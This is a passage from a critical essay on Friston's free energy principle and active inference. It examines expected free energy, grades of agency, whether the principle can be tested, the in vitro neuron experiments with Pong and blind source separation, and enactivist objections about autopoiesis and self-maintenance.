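The lemma does distinguish a particle from its surroundings. The synchronisation map could run in either direction, so that the weather "believed" something about the room. Friston and colleagues argue that the surroundings of a conservative particle won't look purposeful in the same way, because they are noisy and the particle isn't. But then agent and environment differ only in how much noise each contains, and a reliable clock differs from the windy garden around it in the same way.

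### Preferences as usual experiences

The "cost" in the lemma comes from p(s), the probability of the system's own sensory paths. Friston and colleagues say that this density encodes preferences, because it supplies the prior expectations in the generative model. A system therefore prefers what it typically encounters. The lamp in the quiet yard "prefers" an empty yard. If its owner moves it to a busy street, where someone is in view 90% of the time, it "prefers" people, although nobody has changed the lamp itself.

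The definition gives worse results for people. Someone with chronic pain encounters pain every day, so under this definition, pain counts as something they prefer. If preferences are defined by what happens to someone, it is also unclear how anyone could fail to get what they prefer.

Researchers who use active inference as a method also equate preferences with prior beliefs, as *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) does, but they work in the opposite direction, from chosen preferences to behaviour. In one study, Friston and colleagues specify a sequence of points that attract the finger of a simulated arm, and the arm produces something like handwriting. This shows that expectations can drive movement in an agent built that way, but not that an existing system's usual experiences are its goals.

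### A constant that applications need

Suppose one of two water tanks is full, and each is equally likely to be the full one. One gauge always points to the full tank, while another is broken and points to a tank at random. A person who doesn't mind which way a needle points has to choose which gauge to read.

The expected cost is 0.693 nats for both gauges, since each reading has a probability of one half. The working gauge gives 0.693 nats of information and has no ambiguity. The broken one gives no information and has an ambiguity of 0.693 nats. Expected free energy is therefore 0 for the working gauge and 0.693 nats for the broken one, which favours the working gauge, as it should. The whole difference comes from ambiguity, since the risk is zero for both.

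In the noiseless limit where the lemma holds, however, ambiguity is the same for every path, so it can't favour any of them. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for conservative particles. They keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations and thereby behave like conservative particles. That may be good engineering, but the lemma doesn't justify it, because an agent that has to choose between clear and unclear evidence has noisy senses, which the lemma doesn't cover.

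They suggest in a footnote that the lemma might cover such agents if the noise is counted as a fast-changing part of the surroundings. Noise such as television static would then count as highly informative. The broken gauge's reading would be perfectly informative about the random jumps of its own mechanism, so its information gain would rise to 0.693, its ambiguity would fall to zero, and it would tie with the working gauge.

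### Whether it is the free energy of the future

An older argument for expected free energy doesn't require the noise to vanish. If agents minimise free energy, they must expect to go on doing so, so they must choose actions that minimise it in the future. Because future observations are unknown, they have to minimise the *expected* free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) object in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that extending variational free energy into the future doesn't give the quantity called expected free energy.

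The "free energy of the future", proposed as the natural extension of ordinary free energy, averages it over the observations that a plan makes likely. Here o is an observation, x a hidden state, π a plan, q the agent's beliefs and p̃ a model biased towards preferred observations.

free energy of the future = E[ ln q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x) ]

expected free energy = E[ ln q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x) ]

The free energy of the future uses the belief held after the observation, while expected free energy uses the belief held before it. They differ by exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that curiosity is present in expected free energy "by construction" and that it doesn't follow from minimising free energy over time.

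Expected free energy also lacks the property that made variational free energy useful, which is being an upper bound on surprisal. The free energy of the future is still an upper bound on expected surprisal. But expected free energy subtracts the information gain, so it usually lies below expected surprisal, and a low value doesn't guarantee that surprisal is low.

As an alternative, they propose the "free energy of the expected future", which is the divergence between what an agent predicts and what it desires. It contains the same information term. This quantity becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent could use it for both perception and planning. The table shows all three scores for the gauges, assuming exact inference.

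| Score (lower is better) | Working gauge | Broken gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0 | 0.693 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0 |

Only expected free energy favours the working gauge. The free energy of the future is neutral here, although Millidge and colleagues say that it discourages exploration. It penalises the working gauge for changing the person's beliefs and credits it equally for the accuracy of the new ones. Millidge and colleagues expected their own proposal to encourage exploration just as expected free energy does, but it is neutral too. With exact inference, their proposal equals the risk alone, so it differs from expected free energy only by the ambiguity. In the noiseless limit the ambiguity is constant, so the lemma supports both their score and Friston's.

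The objection that exploration doesn't follow from free energy therefore stands. Millidge and colleagues don't oppose using expected free energy in practice. They limit their argument to models with discrete time steps and acknowledge that a deeper connection might exist in continuous time.

Later researchers have tried to derive expected free energy from variational free energy. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) object to an earlier solution that used one objective for the present and another for the future. They keep variational free energy as the only objective and add "epistemic priors" to the generative model. These priors favour plans that leave future states open, states that produce clear observations, and observations that teach the agent about its own model. Minimising variational free energy in the enlarged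 model then minimises expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

The algebra works, but the priors are unusual. A prior normally represents what an agent assumes before inference, whereas these depend on the beliefs that inference is supposed to produce. The negative logarithm of the prior that favours clear observations equals the ambiguity term, apart from a constant. The derivation therefore shows that expected free energy can be written as a variational free energy, but exploration still enters as an assumption. In a later version with the same title, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call the epistemic priors necessary for information-gathering behaviour, which supports Millidge's objection. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds another correction for planning, because free energy otherwise rewards an agent for choosing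 its actions at random.

### Grades of agency

If a lamp can look purposeful, a theory of agency needs a way to distinguish it from a person. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose grading systems by how far their generative models extend in time. They build on the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it carries a programme, while a historical process such as evolution does not. Beni and Friston accept that one can describe evolution as minimising free energy, but they deny that it has human-like agency, which they say requires a model of what would happen if the system acted in different ways.

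With such a model, they say, goals are intended future states that may or may not come about, so people can have goals and the weather can't. This is a much more familiar idea of a goal than the one in the lemma, where preferences are a record of what a system usually encounters. A person can intend to run a marathon without ever having run one.

Beni and Friston also use this criterion to separate reactive behaviour from planning. A feverish body that sweats and a thermostat that switches on a heater are both correcting a deviation that has already happened, whereas someone who packs water for a desert walk is preparing for thirst they don't yet feel. Friston and colleagues make a similar contrast between a bacterium following a chemical trail and an animal exploring out of curiosity, but they are "deliberately vague" about the timescale.

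Psychologists have an experiment that can separate the two. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food sickening. If the rat presses because of the outcome it foresees, it will press less the next time it meets the lever, even before any food appears. If it merely reacts to the lever, it will press as much as before. An experimenter could measure the depth of planning by putting more steps between the action and the altered outcome. The situations would have to be new to the animal, because enough learned reactions can look like planning in familiar ones. There is no obvious way to run such a test on the weather, which fits Beni and Friston's verdict.

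The length of the path in the lemma can't replace this experiment, because one could calculate the expected free energy of a year of the security lamp's behaviour even though the lamp has no plans.

Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, add a grade for systems with beliefs about their own beliefs. They divide the inside of a strange particle into a higher and a lower part. The higher part influences the lower one directly, but the lower part can influence the higher one only through the particle's boundary. An observer can read the higher part as holding a belief about the lower part, which holds beliefs about the world. A longer chain of parts gives beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Their example is a person who suddenly can't taste coffee, is surprised, and introspects and acts accordingly.

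To place a system in this grade, an experimenter would have to change the lower part while holding the senses fixed, and show that the higher part doesn't respond. The definition thus requires that a system lack direct access to its own states, although introspection would seem to require such access. It also seems to admit some office heating systems. Such a system has the required wiring if a central controller sets the target temperature for a smaller controller on each floor and learns the results only from thermometers whose readings it stores. Psychologists who study metacognition in animals look, for example, at whether an animal declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which the wiring condition doesn't predict.

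## Whether the principle can be tested and what it explains

Whether any experiment could count against the free energy principle depends on what kind of claim it is, and its advocates have given several answers. In his abstract for the University of Twente, Ramstead lists some of them: an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every "thing", a foundation for new physical theories, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness. He adds that it is hard to see how all of these could be true at once.

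### A theorem, a method, a law or a manner of speaking

Read as a theorem, the principle is that one can describe any system that meets certain conditions as lowering its free energy. Observations can't refute a theorem, but they can show that a system doesn't meet its conditions. A surveyor whose measurements disagree with Pythagoras's theorem, for example, concludes that the field isn't flat or the corner isn't square. A proof can be wrong, as the 2013 proof was, but showing the error takes mathematics.

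An observation can still show that a particular system doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The claim that every persisting thing fits the theorem can therefore be tested, provided that "thing" is defined independently of those conditions. A cell without a suitable boundary would then be a counterexample. Ramstead and his co-authors make the claim untestable by defining a "thing" as whatever has the boundary.

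*On Bayesian Mechanics* treats the free energy principle as a method, a piece of mathematical reasoning from which scientists derive equations of motion for some class of systems. The equations become an empirical theory only when somebody ties their terms to measurable quantities. Scientists then test them mostly by comparing several models to see which the data support best. Millidge and colleagues call predictive coding and active inference "process theories", and list what each one needs beyond the principle: a generative model, a family of approximate beliefs and a procedure for updating them. Nobody can refute a method, but people may stop using it if they can build equally good models without it.

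Other papers treat the principle as a law of nature. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), which Friston co-authored, derives from it the "testable implication" that any self-organising system distinct from its environment seeks to minimise its variational free energy at every scale. Unless "minimise" has changed meaning, that conflicts with the 2020 reply to Biehl, in which Friston and other colleagues denied that the principle implies this. Of the two versions, an experiment could refute only the one from 2022.

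Friston's path-based paper makes the weakest claim, that a system "looks as if" it infers what is outside it. As-if descriptions can be very useful. For example, people beat weak chess programs by treating them as if they wanted to win, which helps predict their moves. But this works only because people know what counts as winning before the game starts. If they had to infer the program's goal from its moves, they could use that goal to predict the next move only by assuming that it stays the same.

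### What the comparison with least action requires

Friston and his colleagues defend the principle's lack of predictions by comparing it with the principle of least action. In mechanics, the action is the integral over time of a function called the Lagrangian:

S = ∫ L dt

Under the principle of stationary action, a system follows a path for which small changes leave the action S unchanged to first order. For a ball of mass m at height x moving at speed v, the Lagrangian is ½mv² − mgx, and the principle gives an acceleration of −g. For a weight of the same mass displaced by x from equilibrium on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian is ½mv² − ½kx², and the acceleration is −(k/m)x. The principle predicts neither motion without a Lagrangian. For a system with a single variable, it rules out almost nothing, because any smooth law that gives the acceleration in terms of position, speed and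 time has a Lagrangian, at least locally.

The comparison is therefore fair in that neither principle makes predictions until someone supplies a function. But physicists have good evidence for the functions they supply. Someone who drops a stone and measures g as 9.8 metres per second squared can predict that a pendulum one metre long will take 2.0 seconds to swing out and back. If it took 3 seconds, something would be wrong with the Lagrangian.

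In the free energy principle, the generative model takes the place of the Lagrangian. In the 2013 version, the model consists of long-run statistics, so a researcher would have to record the behaviour before writing the model down, and couldn't then claim to have predicted that behaviour from it. In much work with active inference, the researcher chooses the model, including the preferences, and checks whether the simulated agent behaves like the real one. This is closer to physics, but it tests very little if the researcher is free to adjust the preferences until the behaviour matches.

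A better procedure is to estimate the model from some of the data and use it to predict the rest. It would be better still to estimate a rat's generative model from its behaviour in one maze, then use the same parameter values to predict what it does in a different task.

### Whether brain scientists need it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety and the brain, accepts that the principle is a tautology and asks whether it is a useful one. He contrasts it with Noether's theorem, which connects the symmetries of a physical system to quantities that stay constant, such as angular momentum. Anyone who tries to prove from scratch that a lone spinning molecule keeps its angular momentum will end up reproducing most of Noether's proof, so physicists can hardly avoid the theorem. Byrnes has not yet found a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to state with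 the free energy principle than without it. For example, people can understand the idea that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors without having heard of Friston.

Byrnes's best argument is against claims such as "in order to minimise free energy, the agent learns a model of its environment". A very simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings would have no use for machinery for learning about them. The principle would still apply to it, because it would keep itself intact, so learning can't follow from the principle. Byrnes compares the claim to saying that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of mechanics that applies to stars and to everything else.

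Byrnes also asks what happens when two thermostats, set to 19 and 21 degrees, control one heater. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, it comes on below 19, but if one call is enough, it comes on below 21. This is easy to see if one thinks of the system as a feedback loop. Byrnes expects someone who thinks of the room as "predicting" a constant temperature to struggle. The difficulty is that the surprisal of each temperature depends on how often the room is at that temperature, which depends on the wiring. So one has to work out what the heater does before one can write down what the room "expects".

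Byrnes's other main complaint is that the theory merges things that work differently. When a sensory prediction fails, the brain immediately receives the input it should have predicted, but when an action fails, it doesn't find out which other action would have succeeded. It therefore needs a different way to learn from failed actions. He also thinks that saying a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer both "predict" hides what is special about the computer, which builds a signal now to match one that arrives later.

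Roman Leventov, who defends active inference as a theory of agency, answered Byrnes point by point. He sees generality as the purpose of the principle, because nobody knows what design an advanced AI will have and researchers need concepts that don't depend on it. "Reward" suits a system trained by reinforcement learning, but he thinks that "goal", understood as a belief about future observations, also suits a language model. He considers control theory incomplete for brains and trained networks, because nobody designed them part by part as engineers design a heating system. He also complains that Byrnes never defines the difference between explicit and implicit prediction, which philosophers have discussed at length in debates about representation.

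Leventov agrees that the brain probably uses separate algorithms for perception and action, but argues that their combination also needs describing because they are coupled inside one animal. He compares them to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Studying each network alone would miss what happens when they train against each other. This is a good answer to the charge that a unified description is useless, but it doesn't show that minimising free energy is the right unified description.

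Byrnes also imagines a lizard that regulates its temperature by reinforcement learning. Leventov objects that this description is imposed on the lizard just as much as active inference is, and that scientists should find out which predicts its behaviour better. That would be right for a real lizard, but Byrnes replies that the brain in his example literally carries out a textbook algorithm, neuron by neuron. Leventov accepts that describing the algorithm is then more precise.

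Leventov's case is strongest on generality. Natural selection covers both bacteria and human brains and has explained a good deal about both, which counts against Byrnes's remark that a principle covering bacteria is a poor place to start on brains. But biologists get those explanations by adding facts about variation, inheritance and environment, and some of the resulting predictions turn out to be false. Byrnes also asks for an example of something that keeps itself intact and is *not* an active inference agent. A thermostat with a heater is the obvious candidate, but Leventov says it is one too, in the way that every "group" in algebra is also a "semigroup", although he agrees that describing it so is unhelpful. Because the category includes thermostats, placing an unfamiliar machine in it doesn't show whether the machine makes plans.

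Leventov could answer the argument about uniform surroundings with a point he makes elsewhere, that in the technical sense even a rock "learns", because its temperature reflects the air's. But this makes the claim about learning true only by dropping everything a biologist would mean by the word, such as a lasting change that alters what the animal does next time, so Byrnes's argument succeeds.

It weakens Leventov's position less than one might expect. He thinks that the principle concerns beliefs about the present, whereas active inference adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing between actions. He therefore treats active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it, which fits the trouble others have had in deriving expected free energy. Byrnes does not object to proposing that a part of the cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference and then testing the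 proposal. He and Leventov still disagree about whether such proposals gain anything from the principle. As an example of a result that would be hard to understand without active inference, Leventov cites an experiment in which neurons in a dish appeared to learn a video game.

### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan and his team grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. They connected the chips to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must intercept a moving ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture, and the location and rate of the stimulation encoded the ball's position. Activity in one set of "motor" regions moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

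The team based the training signal on the free energy principle. They reasoned that if neurons act to make their input less surprising, unpredictable stimulation after a mistake should teach them to avoid the mistake. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular burst at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received random stimulation at 5 pulses a second for four seconds, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

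In the main experiment, the team compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the following 15. They analysed 399 sessions:

- 138 with human cells, from 11 cultures
- 101 with mouse cells, from 9 cultures
- 80 with chips that held only the liquid medium
- 42 in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball
- 38 in which random noise from a computer moved the paddle

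Only the cultures that received information about the ball lengthened their rallies over the session, and in the last 15 minutes both kinds of culture did better than every control group. Non-neural cells did not improve. The noise-driven paddle moved more than the others without scoring better, so movement alone doesn't explain the result.

The evidence is weaker than the published statistics suggest. For the human cells, Kagan and colleagues report a p value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A paired test gives this value if it treats all 138 sessions as independent, but they came from 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another. The human cells also started worse than the chips without cells, so some of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Sceptics reading the published graphs put the average at around one hit per rally, with a paddle that covers close to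 half the width of the court. Byrnes doubts that the cultures learned the game at all and suspects selective analysis.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss.

| Condition | After a miss | Longer rallies over the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Random stimulation, then a restart in a random direction | Yes |
| Silent | No stimulation for the same time, then a restart in a random direction | No significant change |
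| No feedback | The ball bounces and play continues | No significant change |

In the later part of the session, cultures in the silent condition did better than those given no feedback but worse than those given random stimulation. Kagan and colleagues take this ranking to support their account, on which cultures learn more as the consequence of a miss becomes less predictable.

Kagan and colleagues' recordings fit the principle less well. They used the entropy of the neurons' own activity as a stand-in for average surprisal. As they had predicted, it was lower during play than at rest and rose after random stimulation. But once they adjusted for the number of spikes, it rose even higher after silence. If the cultures were learning to avoid whatever made their own activity less orderly, they should have learned at least as well from silence. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the unpredictability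 of the input matters instead, and call their findings supportive but "not conclusive". They couldn't calculate free energy itself because they didn't estimate a generative model for the cultures.

A simpler explanation is also possible: the bursts after hits may have reinforced whatever the culture had just been doing. Kagan and colleagues note that high firing rates can strengthen connections between neurons. The burst after a hit is more predictable than the stimulation after a miss, but it also lasts a fortieth as long, and its pulses come twenty times as fast. An experiment could separate the two explanations by matching the number, rate, strength and duration of the pulses, so that the two signals differed only in whether the order of the pulses was predictable or random. Another experiment could swap the signals. If unpredictability drives the learning, cultures that receive random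 pulses after hits and regular ones after misses should learn to miss.

If no culture had improved, a defender of the principle could have said that random pulses are not surprising under the culture's own model, much as Friston says that darkness is surprising under a person's model. The failure would have counted against the hypothesis that cortical neurons reorganise to escape unpredictable stimulation, but not against the principle. For the same reason, the actual result supports only that hypothesis. Byrnes points out that one can't explain the Pong result by the raw unpredictability of the input and then use a different meaning of surprise to deal with the dark room.

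Later work with the same system addresses other questions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares how many games mouse and human cell cultures need to learn with how many deep reinforcement learning needs, in which an artificial neural network learns from rewards. This comparison doesn't show whether the cultures minimise free energy, because a fast learner might be doing that or something else. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* analyses 437 sessions from 24 cultures, 262 of them with the game running, and looks for patterns of activity that distinguish successful from unsuccessful learning. The principle can't explain that difference by itself, because it applies equally to a culture that improves at Pong and one that never does, since both persist equally well.

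### Predicting how a culture will learn

Another series of experiments tested a much more specific model. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo, 2015) reported that rat neurons in a dish could learn to respond to one of two mixed signals, a task similar to following one voice at a noisy party. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) then tested whether the responses matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

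In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how cultured neurons would learn. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, once a second. Half of the 32 stimulating electrodes copied the first source 75% of the time and the second 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Each culture went through 100 sessions of 256 seconds. Over these sessions, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in strengthening synapses reduced the effect, which suggests that the neurons were learning.

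The team modelled each group of neurons with a standard equation. Its activity x, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at

x = sig(W o + h)

where o is the pattern of stimulation, W holds the strengths of the connections, h sets how easily the neurons fire, and sig is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A Bayesian observer would calculate the probability that a source is on with a formula of the same shape. The evidence from the electrodes takes the place of W o, and part of h corresponds to the logarithm of the prior odds. A prior of 0.5 adds nothing. A prior of 0.8 adds ln 4, or 1.386, so the observer leans towards "on" before any evidence arrives, like a neuron that fires too readily.

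This suggested a test with drugs. Bicuculline makes the neurons more excitable and diazepam makes them less so. In simulations, priors of 0.8 and 0.2 both disrupted learning. Both drugs also disrupted learning in the cultures, in 6 experiments with bicuculline and 7 with diazepam, compared with 30 with neither drug. The match is encouraging, but it does little to favour a Bayesian theory over others, since under most accounts of learning, a network that is far too excitable or far too quiet would be expected to learn poorly.

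The prediction of later learning is more impressive. Isomura and colleagues integrated the equation for the neurons' activity to obtain a cost function, and showed that it has the same form as variational free energy under a particular generative model. They then derived a learning rule by assuming that changes in the connections lower the same function. After fitting the model to sessions 1 to 10, they predicted sessions 11 to 100 without using further recordings. The error in the connection strengths stayed below 4%, and they say they could predict more than 80% of the responses in session 100.

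Here the researchers obtained the function from one set of data and tested it on another. The assumption that activity and learning lower a single function also restricts which learning rules are possible once the neurons' response is known. This constraint is incomplete because the integration leaves an unknown term that depends only on the connection strengths. The researchers treat this term as negligible, and they also assume a particular relation between the connection strengths and the firing threshold.

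The "observed" connection strengths came from fitting the same model to the later recordings, not from direct measurement, so the 4% figure partly compares the model with itself. The prediction of responses is better evidence, but every session repeated the same random sequence, so the model was predicting later responses to a familiar input. The evidence would be stronger if the model also predicted responses to a new sequence, and did so better than rival learning rules fitted to the same ten sessions.

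Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that the neurons perform Bayesian inference, because someone could write down the same learning rule without mentioning beliefs or free energy and get identical predictions. The rule combines Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens a connection when both ends are active together, with homeostatic plasticity, which keeps activity within bounds. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures carry out variational Bayesian inference. But the study is good evidence for the learning rule, and the free energy principle deserves some credit for leading the team to it.

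Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they rest their case on prediction rather than on finding a free energy description of the cultures. But if the predictions had failed, they would have had to give up the generative model, the equation for the neurons or the assumption of a shared cost function. They could again have kept the principle. The title "experimental validation of the free-energy principle" is therefore misleading, because the paper is a careful test of one model.

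The cultures in this experiment also could not influence the pulses they received, so the results are evidence about inference and learning but not about action. Kagan's cultures could act, but without a generative model his team could not predict how quickly they would learn or how well they would eventually play.

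## Whether avoiding surprise amounts to self-maintenance

The free energy principle covers cultures of neurons and many things that aren't alive. A stone in a deep cellar, a heated room and a healthy person can all stay within a narrow range of temperatures for a month. Suppose each set of readings forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree. Each distribution then has an entropy of 0.73 nats, so by average surprisal the three are equally good at keeping to their usual states.

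A stone in a cellar, a heated room and a person can all stay near one temperature, but for different reasons. The stone merely persists. If the cellar cools by 10 degrees, so does the stone. The room has a heater that responds to the cold. If the walls lose a certain amount of heat for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and the heater adds nine times that amount for each degree the room cools, then a 10-degree fall outside cools the room by only one degree. A person regulates their temperature too, but also produces and repairs the body that does the regulating. Many critics of Friston think the free energy principle captures persistence and perhaps regulation, but misses self-production.

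Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, use the term "pebble challenge" for the problem of distinguishing a pebble from an organism. In their example of an egg-and-spoon race, the egg is the internal state, the spoon the sensory state and the runner the environment. The egg's sensations stay within tight bounds as long as the runner is careful, so its surprisal is low even though the egg does nothing to keep it low. Van Es and Kirchhoff report an early answer by Friston and the neuroscientist Klaas Stephan, that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and stays out of equilibrium, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. This distinguishes the plant from the stone, but not from a room with a gas heater, which also exchanges matter and energy and stays out of equilibrium.

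### Producing oneself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined self-production precisely and called it autopoiesis. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components that keep the network going and mark it off from its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes make the fats of the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so they can keep working. A crystal growing in a solution also organises itself and lasts, but it isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't regenerate the processes that formed it.

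Enactivists, who hold that mind is continuous with the way living things maintain themselves, have extended the idea beyond cell chemistry. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) defines a network as operationally closed if every process in it enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. Such a network can still exchange matter with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gives off waste. The network is precarious if its processes would break down without one another.

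An equation for a single chemical shows how precariousness differs from stability. Let m be the amount of a catalyst that helps to make more of itself from food and also steadily breaks down, with time in hours:

dm/dt = 2.5 m² / (1 + m²) − m

Production and breakdown of the catalyst balance at m = 2. Small disturbances die away, so a recording of m would look much like a recording of the room's temperature. Below m = 0.5, breakdown outpaces production and m falls to zero. If the food runs out, m drops from 2 to 0.5 in about 1.4 hours, so the catalyst recovers if food returns after one hour but not after two. A heater, by contrast, will still warm the room if someone switches it on after two weeks off.

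Unlike the heated room, the catalyst is precarious, though this difference appears only when somebody interrupts the supply. A flame is precarious in much the same way, and the catalyst is still far from being a cell because it makes no boundary.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave bases her criticism of Friston on the difference between systems whose activity depends on their activity, which include even the planet's water cycle, and systems whose *existence* depends on it. Her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the transmission network at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand and calling on reserves, such as a hydroelectric station in Wales, when demand rises. Its operation depends on its own success, because it runs on electricity and its backup generators can run for only a limited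 time. But a blackout leaves its transistors and wires intact, so it can resume work when the power returns. A cell must stay active to exist, because its enzymes and membrane are unstable and only the metabolism they make possible keeps replacing them.

Bacterial spores complicate her contrast. They can lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism and revive when water and food return, which makes them look more like the control centre than like her bacterium. She could reply that the bacterium had to be active to build the spore, and that an active cell is still precarious. That seems right, but it makes precariousness depend on what an organism is doing at the time rather than being a constant feature of its material. The control centre's wires also corrode eventually, so the contrast is partly a matter of timescale.

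Nave thinks operational closure is too weak a definition of autonomy, because it leaves out how structure and activity depend on each other. She prefers closure of constraints, an idea from Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. A constraint in their sense is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction or a blood vessel directs blood flow. A set of constraints is closed when its members depend on one another for their production and repair. A cell therefore has to work to obtain the energy it uses to rebuild itself, and Nave argues that only systems of this kind have their own existence as a goal.

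Nave extended the critique in a book, *A Drive to Survive*. According to Penguin Random House's description, as it became clear that the principle applies to any stable inanimate system, some advocates began to use it to argue that living things have no distinctive kind of purpose. Nave thinks this is a mistake. The principle's failure to distinguish living things from inanimate ones doesn't show that there is no difference, just as a thermometer that gives the same reading for ice and boiling water doesn't show that they are equally hot.

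### Whether blankets and inference describe autonomy

Kirchhoff, Ramstead, Friston and others have argued that the principle already describes autonomy. They identify the boundary that metabolism needs with a Markov blanket. On their account, an organism that keeps itself alive is preserving its blanket, and larger organisms have blankets within blankets. Ramstead and other colleagues have claimed that the Markov blanket is a statistical formulation of operational closure. If that were true, the mathematics would already include what the enactivists say is missing.

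But a blanket can exist without closure. In the row of temperatures with equal influences in both directions, the wall is an exact Markov blanket between the room and the outdoors, although neither makes or repairs the wall. Nesting blankets doesn't establish closure either, because a parcel inside a crate inside a warehouse also has boundaries within boundaries. The enactivists ask for a relation of production, but a Markov blanket only specifies which variables are independent of which.

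Closure can also exist without a blanket. Ionising radiation can damage a cell's DNA without acting through the membrane or any sense organ, and the cell may repair the damage and carry on. A bacterium also keeps itself distinct from its surroundings by internal means, such as CRISPR, an immune system that cuts up the genes of invading viruses. In an account based on closure, this defence helps maintain the cell's identity just as the membrane does. Dividing the cell into a boundary and an interior hides this shared role.

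The appeal to active inference is more promising, because it concerns what organisms do. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argue that an agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, be the source of some of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by norms. The second requirement, called interactional asymmetry, explains why closing a window is an action but being knocked over by the wind is not.

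Kiverstein and colleagues think that active inference can express this asymmetry. They distinguish "mere" active inference, in which an observer can describe two coupled pendulums as inferring each other's states, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects actions that lower its expected free energy. Only a system of the adaptive kind actively changes its relation to its environment. Their example is a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards food.

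An observer can also describe a device that merely reacts, such as the security lamp, in terms of expected free energy. So the distinction has to rest on whether something inside the system compares possible outcomes and acts on the comparison. An experimenter can test that, but the electricity grid's control centre would pass more easily than a bacterium. The control centre would also score higher on the criterion that Beni and Friston propose, which grades agents by how far ahead their models reach. A machine can plan days ahead without maintaining any of its own parts, while a bacterium produces nearly all of its own parts and plans a few seconds ahead at most. Depth of planning and self-production therefore have to be assessed separately.

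Aguilera and colleagues object, from the opposite direction, that the principle's assumptions allow only symmetrical interaction between a system and its surroundings. Kiverstein and colleagues count this among the main challenges to their view. But the asymmetry Aguilera and colleagues have in mind concerns how strongly variables influence one another, whereas interactional asymmetry requires the agent to alter the coupling itself, as a person does by closing the window. In the one-way row of temperatures, influence is as asymmetrical as possible, yet neither the weather nor the room is an agent. Allowing asymmetrical influence would therefore remove an obstacle to modelling agents, but it would not explain what agency is.

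Ramstead answers the enactivists in another way in remarks transcribed in *The Physics of Survival*. He points out that lowering variational free energy relative to a generative model is equivalent to maximising entropy under constraints, and connects this with the enactivists' talk of constraint closure. The equivalence is easiest to see for surprisal. Suppose the average of some quantity J(x) has to equal a given number. The distribution with the highest entropy that meets this condition satisfies

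−ln p(x) = λ J(x) + constant

where λ is a number that makes the average come out right. For the healthy person's temperature, J is the squared distance from 37 degrees, its average is 0.25, and λ is 2. A state that strains the constraint is then, by the same measure, a surprising one.

The mathematics is sound, but the formula uses "constraint" in a different sense from Montévil and Mossio's. The formula's constraint is a condition on an average, and the room gets the same λ as the person. Their constraints on the person's temperature include skin and blood vessels, which the body has to build. Neither J nor λ depends on what built these structures. Expressing constraint closure in these terms would require variables for the condition of each structure and equations for how the structures maintain one another. Someone could write those equations, and they would then contain the interesting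 claims.

Van Es and Kirchhoff see the need for such an addition. They accept that the principle as it stands seems unable to distinguish pebbles from organisms, and they propose using its tools to express precarious operational closure. Their position is weaker than the claim that Markov blankets already capture autonomy, but easier to defend.

Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer doubt that even this can succeed while the principle relies on steady states. They raise the familiar objection about growth, but they also argue that living things change the equations that describe them. A person who learns to drive acquires new skills, habits and ways for the world to affect them. A model of the person before the first lesson might not contain the variables needed to describe these changes. Friston's path-based version of the principle answers only part of this objection, because it drops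 the steady state but keeps a fixed law of motion.

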